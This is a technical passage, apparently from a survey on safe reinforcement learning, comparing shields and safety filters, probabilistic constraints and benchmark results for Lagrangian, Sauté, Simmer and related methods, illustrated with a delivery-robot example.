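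Model-predictive shielding had an easier problem because it was given the exact dynamics, with no noise or disturbances. The lack of a backup controller made the problem harder for CPO and Lagrangian PPO.

Goodall reports temporary violations early in training, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated. The guarantee doesn't yet apply at this stage, when the agent knows least about its environment.

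The hopping robot's perfect score is also less impressive because the shield intervened at every step. The backup controller was always in charge, and the robot collected only the reward for staying upright. Goodall had derived that controller from the simulator's dynamics, and its invariant set was too small for the agent to choose any actions itself. According to Goodall, finding large enough invariant sets for such complex machines remains an open problem.

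### Learning the safe set itself

Hashimoto and colleagues learn the safe set instead of a full model of the dynamics. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the probability of moving from state $x$ under action $u$ into any set $A$ is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the state and action:

$$P(A \mid x,u) = w_1(A)\,\phi_1(x,u) + \dots + w_d(A)\,\phi_d(x,u).$$

The designer knows the features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ but not the weights, which depend only on $A$. The expected value of any function of the next state is then a weighted sum of the features, so the designer can estimate it by ordinary regression.

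The algorithm starts with all states that satisfy the safety limits. It works backwards over $N$ steps to estimate the probability of staying in the set from each state, and subtracts a margin that is larger where data are scarce. It then removes every state whose reduced estimate is below $1-\varepsilon$ and repeats the calculation with the smaller set until no more states are removed.

The result is only a candidate, because the set was chosen using the same data that suggested it was safe. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore test it on a second, independently collected data set. If it passes, they certify with confidence $\eta$ that from every state in the set, some policy keeps the system inside for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This guarantee is weak for longer runs. With $N = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the guaranteed probability of staying inside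 for 100 steps is only $0.99^{100}$, or 37%.

The agent also needs an initial safe set and a list of safe actions in it, so that it can collect the first data safely.

The test uses a modified version of MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Each learner had 30 training runs with the shield and 30 without it.

| Learner | Runs with no unsafe step, without and with shield | Runs that reached the goal, without and with shield |
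| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 9, 30 | 23, 28 |
| SARSA (a simpler learner) | 9, 30 | 23, 20 |

The improvement in safety is large, but the experiment doesn't test the guarantee. The margin for uncertainty came from a tuning parameter, not the theoretical confidence level. The car also moves deterministically, and the linear form can't exactly describe a deterministic system with infinitely many different next states using a finite number of features. Hashimoto and colleagues present the linear form as a practical compromise rather than a claim about physical systems, and call the experiment a proof of concept.

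### When the agent can't observe the state

All these methods except Goodall's assume that the shield knows the current state, or at least the part of it that matters for safety. If it doesn't, the shield has to track every state the system might be in, given the actions and observations so far. To guarantee safety with probability one, it can allow an action only if that action is safe in all of those states.

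A delivery robot with no damage sensor, for example, can't tell (Corridor, 0) from (Corridor, 1). The shield has to block pushing in both states, so the most reward the robot can safely earn is 2, the same as for a policy that ignores the budget.

An accurate sensor doesn't necessarily help. Suppose it detects damage 99% of the time and never gives a false alarm. After a clean reading, there is still about a 0.1% chance that the robot is damaged, and the shield has to block pushing because that chance isn't zero. A robot that pushed after every clean reading would exceed its budget in 0.02% of runs. False alarms would be less of a problem, since they would only make the robot retreat unnecessarily.

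The designer must therefore know which observations are possible in each state, as well as which transitions are possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that existing shields for partially observable environments still require knowledge of the dynamics that matter for safety. The computation also becomes harder because the shield works with sets of states. Ten states that the agent can't tell apart can form 1,023 non-empty sets.

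Goodall allows for noisy sensors by starting the prediction from an ellipsoid around the measured state instead of a single point. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, the guarantee can only hold with some probability. Certainty would require a firm bound on the sensor's error.

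## Measuring what is blocked and what it costs in reward

Each gap in the designer's knowledge makes a sound filter stricter, and a filter that only lets the agent stand still would satisfy many safety limits. A designer therefore needs to know how much a filter blocks, why, and how much reward the agent loses as a result.

### Four ways to count

Four numbers describe how conservative a filter is. The table gives them for the delivery robot with a budget of 1, counting only the states where the robot has a decision to make.

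| Measure | How to calculate it | Robot with a retreat | Robot without a retreat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe states | States in the safe set, out of all states that are still within the limit | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Blocked actions | Blocked state-action pairs, out of all pairs in safe states | 1 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Intervention rate | Steps in which the filter changes the proposed action, if the robot always proposes the short route and pushing | 5% | 100% |
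| Unnecessary blocks | Blocked pairs that a more accurate model would allow, out of all blocked pairs | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The filter blocks a single action in both versions, but the block has a much larger effect when there is no retreat. With a retreat, the filter blocks pushing after damage, which matters in one run in ten. Without a retreat, it blocks the short route at Start, so the robot never reaches the corridor.

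The water tank's safe set contains 579 of 588 states (98%), yet the shield blocks 395 of the 1,158 actions in those states (34%). Of the blocked actions, 383 would move the valve during its holding time, which the rule forbids anyway. Only the other 12 concern the water level. A designer who wants to know how cautious the shield is should count those separately.

To find unnecessary blocks, the designer computes a second filter from a better model and compares the two. Suppose the designer assumed an inflow of up to 3 litres per second when the true maximum is 2. When the valve is free to move, the shield blocks 16 actions instead of 12, so a quarter of these blocks are unnecessary. If a better model of the whole task is impractical to build, the designer can model a small part of it and compare the filters there.

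Counting every state equally can mislead, because an agent rarely visits most of them. If the robot with a retreat takes the short route, the filter blocks an average of 2.5% of the options at each decision, compared with 17% when all states count equally. But weighting by visits leaves out any region that the filter makes unreachable, such as the corridor for the robot without a retreat, so reporting both figures is best.

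The intervention rate depends on the agent as well as the filter. Once the robot has learned to retreat after damage, the rate falls from 5% to zero, although the filter still blocks the same action. With a mask, there are no interventions to count because the agent never proposes a blocked action. The nearest equivalent is the probability that the policy would give to blocked actions if the designer removed the mask.

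### Finding out why a filter is strict

A designer can look for the cause of the lost reward by changing one thing, recomputing the filter and measuring how much the best safe reward rises. The table shows five separate examples based on the robot.

| Cause | Example | Change | Best safe reward, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny probabilities count fully | Pushing causes damage once in a million attempts | Ignore this damage | 9, 10 |
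| Coarse abstraction | Pushing is harmless when the corridor is empty, as it is half the time, but the model has only one kind of corridor | Model empty and crowded corridors separately | 9, 9.5 |
| Wide uncertainty | The data don't rule out damage from retreating | Collect more data on retreating | 2, 9 |
| Missing memory | The filter doesn't know the remaining budget | Add the budget to the state | 2, 9 |
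| Missing recovery action | The robot can't retreat | Make a retreat possible | 2, 9 |

Of these changes, only ignoring tiny probabilities gives up the guarantee, because the robot then exceeds its budget in one run in ten million. The designer can sort the blocked actions by risk to see how many are blocked because of a tiny probability. With TempestPy, the library by Pranger and Könighofer, the user can change the threshold and count the allowed actions without solving the model again.

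A little more data can be enough to recover lost reward. In the earlier example, 36 harmless retreats were enough to rule out damage from retreating, and ruling it out raises the robot's reward by 7 per run. More data don't help when a recovery action is missing, because the filter correctly blocks the short route. The designer then has to change the machine itself. To find where a recovery action would be most useful, the designer can add an imaginary harmless action to one state of the model at a time and recompute the best reward.

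Testing one change at a time can also give the wrong answer when two causes overlap. Suppose the robot can't retreat and its filter doesn't account for the budget. Fixing either problem alone leaves the best safe reward at 2, which might suggest that neither matters, but fixing both raises it to 9. The designer should therefore also start with every improvement in place and remove one at a time.

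### Splitting up the lost reward

A comparison between a safe agent and an unrestricted one mixes several kinds of loss. To separate them, the designer needs four values for the same task:

1. the reward of the best policy with no limit;
2. the reward of the best policy that keeps the average cost within the budget;
3. the reward of the best policy that keeps every run within the budget;
4. the average reward of the learned policy.

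The gap between the first two values is the reward lost by limiting the average. The next gap is the additional reward lost by enforcing the limit on every run. The remaining loss comes from imperfect learning or an overly strict filter, and comparing the results with the best reward achievable under the filter shows how much each contributes.

| Version of the robot, budget of 1 | No limit | Limit on the average | Limit on every run |
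| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observes its budget and can retreat | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Doesn't observe its budget but can retreat | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Observes its budget but can't retreat | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Limiting the average damage does not reduce the reward here, because even a robot that always pushes has an expected damage of only 0.3. Enforcing the limit on every run reduces the reward by 1 if the robot observes its budget and can retreat, and by 8 otherwise.

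Suppose a robot has both but still retreats by mistake in one of every ten undamaged corridor visits. It earns 8.1, 1.9 less than the unconstrained robot. The constraint accounts for 1 of this gap and imperfect learning for the other 0.9, which is the most that further training can recover.

In a small finite model, a designer can compute the first three values exactly. For most large simulated tasks they are unknown, so researchers compare trained policies instead. These comparisons need to include how often each policy breaks the limit, because an unsafe policy may owe its higher reward to its violations. *SB-TRPO* (2025) selects the best reward only from methods that are safe with a probability of at least 50%, and the safest method only from those with a positive reward. Fifty percent is far too low for an almost-sure constraint, but the rule keeps a method that is usually unsafe, or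 one that does nothing useful, from ranking first.

### Small changes in the budget, large changes in reward

For the robot without a retreat, the best safe reward is 2 with a budget of 1 and 10 with a budget of 2. A budget of 2 covers damage both on the short route and from pushing, so the robot can take the short route and push in every run. A budget of 1.99 doesn't cover both, and the best safe reward is still 2.

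McMahan and Zhu prove that the value can jump when the budget changes slightly. It can also jump when the costs change slightly, but not when the rewards do, so a small error in measuring costs can matter much more than a small error in measuring rewards. If the designer overestimates the reward for pushing by 1%, the calculated value rises from 10 to 10.1. Overestimating each damage by 1% instead lowers it from 10 to 2, because two of them then appear to total 2.02, which exceeds the budget of 2.

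Under an expected-cost constraint, the best average reward rises without such a jump. As the limit on expected damage rises from 0 to 0.3, the robot takes the short route more often, and its best average reward rises in a straight line from 2 to 10. Under an almost-sure constraint, the designer has to compute the value separately for each budget of interest, because a slightly larger budget doesn't always bring slightly more reward.

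The calculation can also show whether making the machine more robust is worthwhile. If a stronger bumper let a robot withstand two damages instead of one, it would add 8 units of reward per run for the robot without a retreat but only 1 for the robot that has a retreat.

### Why a tighter average is a poor substitute

McMahan and Zhu's result implies that a designer who keeps a Lagrangian method and lowers the limit on the average until the test runs contain no violations can lose an arbitrary amount of reward. They also warn that a smaller budget may leave no policy that satisfies it.

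The robot example shows why this happens. Compared with the long route, taking the short route and always pushing adds 8 units of reward for 0.3 units of expected damage, or 26.7 per unit of damage. Retreating after damage adds 7 for 0.28, or 25 per unit. The method limits average damage, and the unsafe behaviour gains more reward per unit of it, so the method keeps that behaviour and meets a tighter limit by taking the short route less often.

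| Limit on expected damage | Runs on the short route | Runs over budget | Average reward | Chance that 1,000 test runs contain no violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 100% | 2% | 10 | Practically zero |
| 0.15 | 50% | 1% | 6 | 0.004% |
| 0.01 | 3.3% | 0.07% | 2.27 | 51% |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 0.007% | 2.03 | 94% |

By the time the test runs are likely to look safe, the robot has lost nearly all the benefit of the short route. It still breaks the limit occasionally, while the budget-aware policy earns a reward of 9 and never breaks it.

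If pushing earned 1,000 instead of 10, the policy with a limit of 0.001 would still earn only about 5, compared with 900 for the budget-aware policy.

### Independent benchmarks of budget-state methods

Researchers who did not develop Sauté RL and Simmer have since compared these budget-state methods with Lagrangian ones.

The largest comparison uses OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe RL algorithms (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, *OmniSafe*, 2023). Its current results, in *On-Policy Algorithms*, cover 14 Safety-Gymnasium benchmark tasks. In six, a simulated robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other eight, a point or car robot drives past hazards to reach goals or buttons. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25.

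| Algorithm | Tasks with an average cost above 25 | Tasks with a lower return than the Lagrangian version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 6 of 14 | |
| PPO, Sauté | 2 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| PPO, Simmer | 4 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 7 of 14 | |
| TRPO, Sauté | 3 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| TRPO, Simmer | 2 of 14 | 12 of 14 |

The budget-state methods thus kept the average cost within the limit more often but usually earned less reward, by an amount that varies widely between tasks. The next table gives the average return of three PPO versions, with the average cost in brackets.

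| Task | No limit | Lagrangian | Sauté |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 6,922 (919) | 2,946 (3) | 2,901 (16) |
| Hopper, speed limit | 2,337 (550) | 962 (14) | 1,651 (18) |
| Car, first goal task | 33.4 (58) | 13.3 (22) | 7.1 (22) |
| Point, first goal task | 25.4 (56) | 13.0 (26) | 7.1 (20) |
| Point, first button task | 27.0 (152) | 4.6 (21) | −1.5 (23) |

On HalfCheetah, nearly all the lost reward comes from having a limit, and the Sauté version earns only 1.5% less than the Lagrangian one. On the car's goal task, it earns 46% less.

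The safety constraint does not explain all of these differences. On Hopper, the Sauté policy earns far more reward than the Lagrangian one and also meets the average limit set for the Lagrangian learner, so that learner failed to find a good policy that was available to it. Its returns also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 753.

Poor learning probably also explains part of Sauté's loss on the four button tasks, where both versions have negative returns. Another OmniSafe method, which ends the episode when the cost reaches the limit, gets returns between 4.3 and 9.5 on these tasks. Ending the episode gives that agent a perfect recovery action, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it shows that an agent can earn a positive return before using up the budget.

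The average cost can be below the limit of 25 even when some runs exceed it. For each Sauté version, the standard deviation of the cost is above 20 on five of the eight navigation tasks. Costs between 0 and 25 can't have a standard deviation above 12.5, or slightly more with the usual correction for small samples, so some of the costs on those five tasks must have exceeded 25.

The results also depend heavily on the implementation or its settings. In the 2023 edition of the table, the TRPO version of Sauté kept its cost within the limit on the point robot's first goal task, at 7, but had a return of only 1.0. Whatever the reason, its return is now 16.2 and its cost is 30, which exceeds the limit. The figures for the Lagrangian version are the same in both editions.

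OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares Lagrangian PPO with the Sauté version of PPO over the whole of training on four tasks. It reports that Lagrangian PPO pursued higher rewards but had larger extreme violations, while the Sauté version had a safer distribution of costs. However, the comparison excludes data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. These may include the worst violations, which matter most for an almost-sure constraint.

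In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) report the share of runs within the limit, which is more informative than an average cost. They compare five methods over six random seeds, again with 10 million training steps and a limit of 25 on the tasks below. Their method, SteinGate, compares the distribution of recent costs with a safe reference distribution and switches from raising the reward to lowering the cost when the two differ too much. EVO models the highest costs using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values. The table gives the share of runs within the limit during the last fifth of training, with the average return of those runs in brackets.

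| Method | Point, goal | Car, goal | Point, circle | Car, circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | 25.8% (19.2) | 25.7% (22.9) | 77.5% (47.2) | 57.8% (18.2) |
| Sauté | 56.3% (14.3) | 57.5% (17.5) | 99.2% (41.3) | 99.8% (14.3) |
| Simmer | 85.8% (12.3) | 69.8% (15.6) | 91.5% (40.8) | 97.7% (14.5) |
| EVO | 98.8% (3.7) | 99.7% (3.2) | 99.0% (44.3) | 99.5% (15.6) |
| SteinGate | 98.7% (9.8) | 99.8% (12.7) | 99.2% (46.2) | 99.7% (16.8) |

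Sauté kept nearly every run within the limit on the circle tasks but just over half on the goal tasks. No method kept every run within the limit on any task, but these were training runs, and the agents may have been less erratic afterward.

The returns in brackets leave out every run that broke the limit, which favours a method whose few safe runs have high returns. CPO has the highest of these returns on all four tasks, but it broke the limit in about three out of four runs on the goal tasks. If runs over the limit count as zero, CPO's return on the point robot's goal task falls to 5.0, compared with 8.0 for Sauté, 9.6 for SteinGate and 10.6 for Simmer. Chemingui and colleagues write that SteinGate consistently has higher returns on safe runs than Sauté and Simmer, but this is not true of either goal task in their table.

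### When a restriction raises the return

The best policy under a filter can't earn more reward than the best policy without one. But agents with a filter sometimes earn more in experiments, because they learn faster or find a good policy that the unrestricted agent misses.

In the grid world with a moving opponent, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for each step. Pranger and Könighofer explain that the shield lets the agent learn the task instead of learning by trial and error how to escape the opponent.

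For example, suppose a goal is 20 steps away, and at each step one of four actions ends the run in failure. An agent that chooses at random survives 20 steps with probability $0.75^{20}$, or about once in 315 runs, so it almost never receives the reward for reaching the goal. With a mask that blocks the fatal actions, it survives every time.

A filter is therefore most likely to help when failures end the run early and the reward comes late. It also helps if the reward already penalizes the actions the filter blocks, because the best policy then avoids them and blocking them loses little reward. In the grid world, being caught reduces the agent's reward by one unit. But damage doesn't reduce the delivery robot's reward, and the filter blocks its highest-reward action, so the best achievable reward falls from 10 to 9.

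A filter adds little if the unrestricted agent already learns the task well. On the quadrotor, discrete PPO did better without a filter than with any that Krasowski and colleagues tried. The effect also depends on the learning algorithm. In the MountainCar test by Hashimoto and colleagues, the shield made DQN reach the goal more often but SARSA less often.

Longer training can show whether a filter only speeds up learning. On the water tank, for example, the shield saved training time but didn't improve the final policy. If the gap remains after much longer training, as it may with the moving opponent, the filter is helping the agent find a policy it would otherwise miss.

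## Allowing a small, stated risk when probability one is too strict

A probability-one shield treats a one-in-a-million accident the same as a likely one. This works well if the agent always has a harmless action available. Suppose, however, that each of the delivery robot's actions, including retreating and the long route, has at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing damage. With a budget of 0, no policy stays within the limit almost surely. With a budget of 1, the mask blocks the short route, which now needs a budget of 2 because the robot could be damaged on the way and again while retreating. The best safe reward falls from 9 to 2, even though the short route would exceed the budget in only one run in ten million.

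The designer can instead use a chance constraint, which permits violations with probability up to $p$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that aim to keep an agent safe with high probability. These shields compute the risk of each decision from the part of the model that matters for safety. In tests on Pac-Man and simulated service robots, learning took orders of magnitude fewer episodes with the shield. However, judging each decision separately doesn't guarantee any particular limit on the risk over the whole run.

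### Small risks that add up

As before, let $\text{risk}(s,a)$ be the probability of a later violation if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as safely as possible. Let $\beta(s)$ be the lowest risk available in $s$. A delta-shield, the name that Heck and colleagues use for this kind of shield, allows an action if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(s,a) \le \beta(s),$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, for example, the agent may take up to twice the lowest available risk. With $\delta = 1$ it has to take the safest action, and with $\delta = 0$ it may do anything.

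Heck and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent makes two decisions. Each time, it can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of causing a violation. It then faces a further 10% risk of violation that it can't avoid.

| Choices | Probability of a violation |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless both times | 10% |
| Risky once | 19% |
| Risky both times | 27.1% |

If the limit is 20%, the agent may take one risky action but not two. At both decisions, the delta-shield compares a risk of 19% with a lowest risk of 10%. If $\delta$ is below about 0.53, it allows the risky action both times and the agent breaks the limit. If $\delta$ is higher, it blocks the risky action both times, although one would be acceptable. No value of $\delta$ works, because whether the second risky action is acceptable depends on whether the agent took the first, and a delta-shield doesn't keep track of earlier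 actions. With twenty such decisions, an agent that always took the risky action would have an 89% chance of a violation.

The ratio can also be too loose or too strict at a single decision. If the limit is 10% and the safest action has a risk of exactly 10%, a delta-shield with $\delta = 0.5$ also allows an action with a risk of 20%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every risky action for any $\delta$ above zero. The robot in (Corridor, 0) can retreat without risk, so a delta-shield never lets it push there, however high the limit is.

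An additive version limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. This avoids the problem with zero, but the risks can still add up. The same is true of a fixed threshold for each action, such as the one in TempestPy.

### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

Memory solves the problem in the two-decision example but not in general. When the constraint must hold with probability one, a shield can be safe and still allow every safe policy. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a decision process for which no shield can do both.

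The proof uses a process with one random event and one decision. The agent enters room A or room B with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and a risky action, which always causes a violation. The probability of a violation may be at most 50%.

| Policy | Probability of a violation | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky in A, harmless in B | 50% | Yes |
| Harmless in A, risky in B | 50% | Yes |
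| Risky in both | 100% | No |

A maximally permissive shield has to allow the first policy's risky action in A and the second policy's risky action in B. It therefore also allows the third policy, which breaks the limit. If the shield blocks the risky action in either room, it interferes with a safe policy.

The probability of a violation depends on what the agent would do in both rooms, but a shield observes only the room the agent is in. Giving the shield memory doesn't help, because the agent has the same past in either room. A program that could inspect the whole policy before the run could tell the three policies apart.

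A 50% limit is unrealistic, but the same argument works for 1%. Suppose the agent enters each room with probability 1% and otherwise finishes safely. Taking the risk in one room then gives a 1% chance of a violation, and taking it in both gives 2%. For limits between 50% and 100%, the original process works unchanged, because the agent can still take the risk in one room but not both. The argument fails at a limit of zero, because a safe policy can't take the risky action in either room.

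### Assuming the best or the worst about other runs

A shield that observes only one run needs an assumption about what the agent would do in other runs. Heck and colleagues build two shields from opposite assumptions.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would act as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the additional risk that the agent has taken, and allows a choice as long as

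$$\sum_{k} \mathbb{P}(h_k)\,\big[\text{risk}(s_k,d_k) - \beta(s_k)\big] \;\le\; p - \beta(s_0).$$

Here $d_k$ is the agent's choice at step $k$, which may be random, and $\mathbb{P}(h_k)$ is the probability of reaching that step by the path the agent took. In the example with two decisions, the right-hand side is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. The first risky action adds 0.09, so the shield allows it. The second would add $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$ and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it.

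The optimistic shield fails in the two-room example. Taking the risk in A adds 0.5 to the total, which is exactly the limit, so the shield allows it. In a run that goes to B instead, the total is still zero, so the shield allows the risk there too. The shield allows every safe policy, but also some unsafe ones.

The pessimistic shield always keeps the risk within the limit, but it blocks some safe policies because it counts the highest risk the agent could take everywhere else. The agent therefore has to choose safer actions first, until the worst-case risk is within the limit. In the example with two decisions, the worst-case risk is 27.1%, so the agent has to lower it by at least 7.1 percentage points. A harmless first action lowers it by 8.1 points, and the agent may then take the risky action at the second decision. In the example with two rooms, the agent can never take a risk, because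 the shield also counts the risk it could take in the other room.

Heck and colleagues therefore define a third type, the saturated shield, which is safe but can't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. A decision process usually has many of them. In the example with two rooms, one saturated shield allows the risk only in A and another only in B. A third lets the agent take the risk with probability up to one half in each room. None of these is more permissive than the others, so the designer has to choose among them.

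Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm that produces one directly, so they work toward one incrementally. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the agent's past choices. For each choice, they compute the worst-case probability of a violation if the shield also allowed it, and add the choice if that probability stays within the limit. The order matters, because an unimportant choice added early can use up the allowed risk and leave too little for a later one.

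The log can also grow while the agent acts, but the shield may change only between runs. If it changed at every step, it would allow the risky action in room A during runs that reached A, and in room B during runs that reached B. The agent would then take the risk in both rooms, and the total risk would again be 100%.

### Tests on fixed agents

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on a small grid with a pit, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task. For each task they used three limits and three agents, making 36 combinations in total. One agent was greedy and ignored safety, one was timid and trained to prefer safe choices, and one acted at random. In every task, some policy avoids violations with certainty.

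The table gives the probability of a violation for four of the combinations and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The last column is for a shield built from a million logged steps.

| Task, agent and limit | No shield | Shield for probability one | Additive delta-shield | Shield built from a log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power management, greedy, 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 5.0% (85%) |
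| Smaller drone task, greedy, 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Larger drone task, greedy, 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 20.0% (74%) |
| Smaller drone task, random, 20% | 96.2% | 0% (72%) | 5.2% (84%) | 0% (72%) |

The additive delta-shield broke the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. It often behaved like either no shield or the shield for probability one. In some cases, such as the last two in the table, it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the alternatives, but a designer couldn't rely on this without checking the result for each agent.

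The pessimistic shield allowed almost nothing more than the probability-one shield. The shields built from a log usually allowed more while staying within the limit. For the greedy agent in the larger drone task, a 20% limit raised the share of allowed choices from 16% to 74%, but a 5% limit raised it only to 26% and a 1% limit had no effect.

In the last row, a million steps of experience did not make the shield more permissive, probably because an agent that acts at random rarely repeats the same sequence of steps, so its choices are seldom already in the shield's log. A version that considers only the current state allowed 81% of the choices in that case, with a 2.7% probability of a violation. On the greedy agent's drone tasks, however, considering only the current state made the shield much stricter.

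The version that builds its log during use was only slightly stricter than the one with a log prepared in advance. Its violation rates came from simulated episodes of 50 steps, which can miss later violations, but the proof of safety doesn't depend on these simulations. In the power-management task, the optimistic shield allowed nearly all of the greedy agent's choices, yet the simulated violation rate was 16%, compared with a calculated 48% without a shield. A more important limitation is that all three agents had fixed policies, so the tests don't show how useful the log is when an agent's choices keep changing as it learns.

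### Carrying the permitted probability in the state

The designer can avoid guessing about other runs by making the agent commit to a plan for them. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number $q$ to the state, which is the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from there. This allowance starts at $p$. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns an allowance $q(s')$ to each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

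$$\sum_a \pi(a)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q, \qquad \beta(s') \le q(s') \le 1.$$

The first condition is that the expected next allowance does not exceed the current one. The second is that every next state receives an allowance at least as large as the lowest risk achievable from that state. A state that breaks the rule has $\beta = 1$, so it needs an allowance of 1.

These conditions are enough to keep the limit. The average allowance over all runs starts at $p$ and never rises. Every run that has broken the rule has an allowance of 1, and every other run has at least 0, so the share of runs that have broken the rule can't exceed the average, which is at most $p$.

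In the example with two rooms, the agent can assign an allowance of 1 to room A and 0 to room B, because their average is 0.5. It can then take the risk in A but not in B. It could also swap the two allowances or assign 0.5 to each room. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agent now gives the shield information about the other room, which an ordinary shield lacks.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that with an exact $\beta$, the best policy under these conditions earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit. In practice, a program approximates $\beta$, and the approximation must not be below the true risk. Ordinary value iteration starts from zero and approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early would make the shield unsafe. They therefore use interval iteration, which also provides an upper bound. As this bound approaches the true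 risk, the best reward under the shield approaches the best safe reward, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below $p$.

The method needs exact transition probabilities for the part of the environment that matters for safety. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, described earlier, applies the same rule to the worst probabilities consistent with the data.

### The robot with a 1% allowance

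Suppose the delivery robot has a damage budget of 1 and may exceed it in 1% of runs. It takes the short route, which leads to (Corridor, 0) with probability 0.1 and to (Corridor, 1) with probability 0.9. Pushing from (Corridor, 1) can't exceed the budget, so that state needs no allowance. The robot can assign everything to (Corridor, 0):

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.01.$$

In (Corridor, 0), it now has an allowance of 0.1. Pushing exceeds the budget with probability 0.2, so the robot may push half the time. Its average reward is

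$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 9.5,$$

compared with 9 under the almost-sure constraint. With a limit of 2%, it can assign 0.2 to (Corridor, 0) and push every time, which restores the full reward of 10.

The robot's state now contains two numbers that are easy to confuse: the remaining budget, measured in units of damage, and the allowance, which is a probability. With a budget of 0 and an allowance of 0.1, any further damage would break the limit, but the robot may take up to a 10% chance of causing that damage.

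The budget falls only when damage occurs and never rises in this example, whereas the allowance rises from 0.01 to 0.1 when the robot reaches (Corridor, 0) and falls to 0 when it reaches (Corridor, 1). The allowance also falls to 0 after a push that turns out to be harmless, because the robot has then used the permitted risk.

An allowance doesn't limit how badly a run breaks the rule. Once the robot has exceeded its budget, its allowance is 1 and the shield permits any action. If the run continues and further damage matters, the designer needs another rule, such as stopping the robot at the first violation.

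### Results with known probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained PPO with this shield on six small tasks and compared it with unshielded PPO, Lagrangian PPO and CPO.

| Task | Permitted probability of a violation | States in the safety model | Training steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media streaming | 0.1% | 462 | 25,000 |
| Grid with bombs, two versions | 5% | 81 and 900 | 25,000 and 100,000 |
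| Crossing a bridge over lava, two versions | 1% | 400 each | 200,000 each |
| Pac-Man | 1% | About 100,000 | 500,000 |

The media-streaming task combines a cost budget with a probability allowance, as the robot example does. The agent fills a buffer at a fast or slow rate and is penalized when the buffer is empty. It may use the fast rate at most 20 times in 40 steps, and the state includes how many times it has already done so. The agent may exceed this budget in one run in a thousand.

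The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training on all the tasks. It reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1 on the bomb and bridge tasks. It learned the bridge tasks much more slowly than unshielded PPO because it had to find a safer way around the lava, while PPO immediately found the direct but dangerous route.

Lagrangian PPO and CPO seemed to learn the constraint, but the shielded agent clearly outperformed both on every task. This comparison favours the shield, which had an exact safety model. The training was also short. The OmniSafe benchmarks train these algorithms for 10 million steps, 20 times as many as the longest run here.

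The measured violation rates are weak evidence that the agent meets the strictest limit. The media-streaming agent trained for about 625 episodes, so even an agent with a 0.1% chance of breaking its limit in each episode would usually have at most one violation. The proof is much stronger evidence, as long as the model is correct.

### Learning the risk instead of modelling it

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extends this approach to environments for which the designer has no model. Its method, ProSh, limits the expected total cost. If a run has a cost of 1 when it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a violation, apart from the discount discussed below.

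ProSh trains a neural network, the backup critic, to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action. The agent's state includes a risk budget $x$, and the agent proposes a probability and a risk budget for each action. The shield raises any proposed budget that is lower than the critic's estimate. If the average of the resulting budgets, $t$, exceeds $x$, the shield mixes the agent's policy with the action that the critic considers safest. Without discounting, the probability of switching to that action is

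$$\lambda = \frac{t-x}{t-b},$$

where $b$ is the estimated cost of the safest action. Suppose the robot is in (Corridor, 0) with $x = 0.1$ and proposes to push every time. With an accurate critic, $t = 0.2$ and $b = 0$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ and the robot pushes half the time, as before.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the critic is. If $\Delta$ is its largest error for any state and action, and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs, then the expected discounted cost from an initial budget $x_0$ is at most

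$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

provided that $x_0$ is large enough to cover the lowest cost that the critic considers achievable. (The paper gives slightly different versions of the error term elsewhere, but all of them grow in proportion to $\Delta/(1-\gamma_c)$ when $\gamma_c$ is close to 1.)

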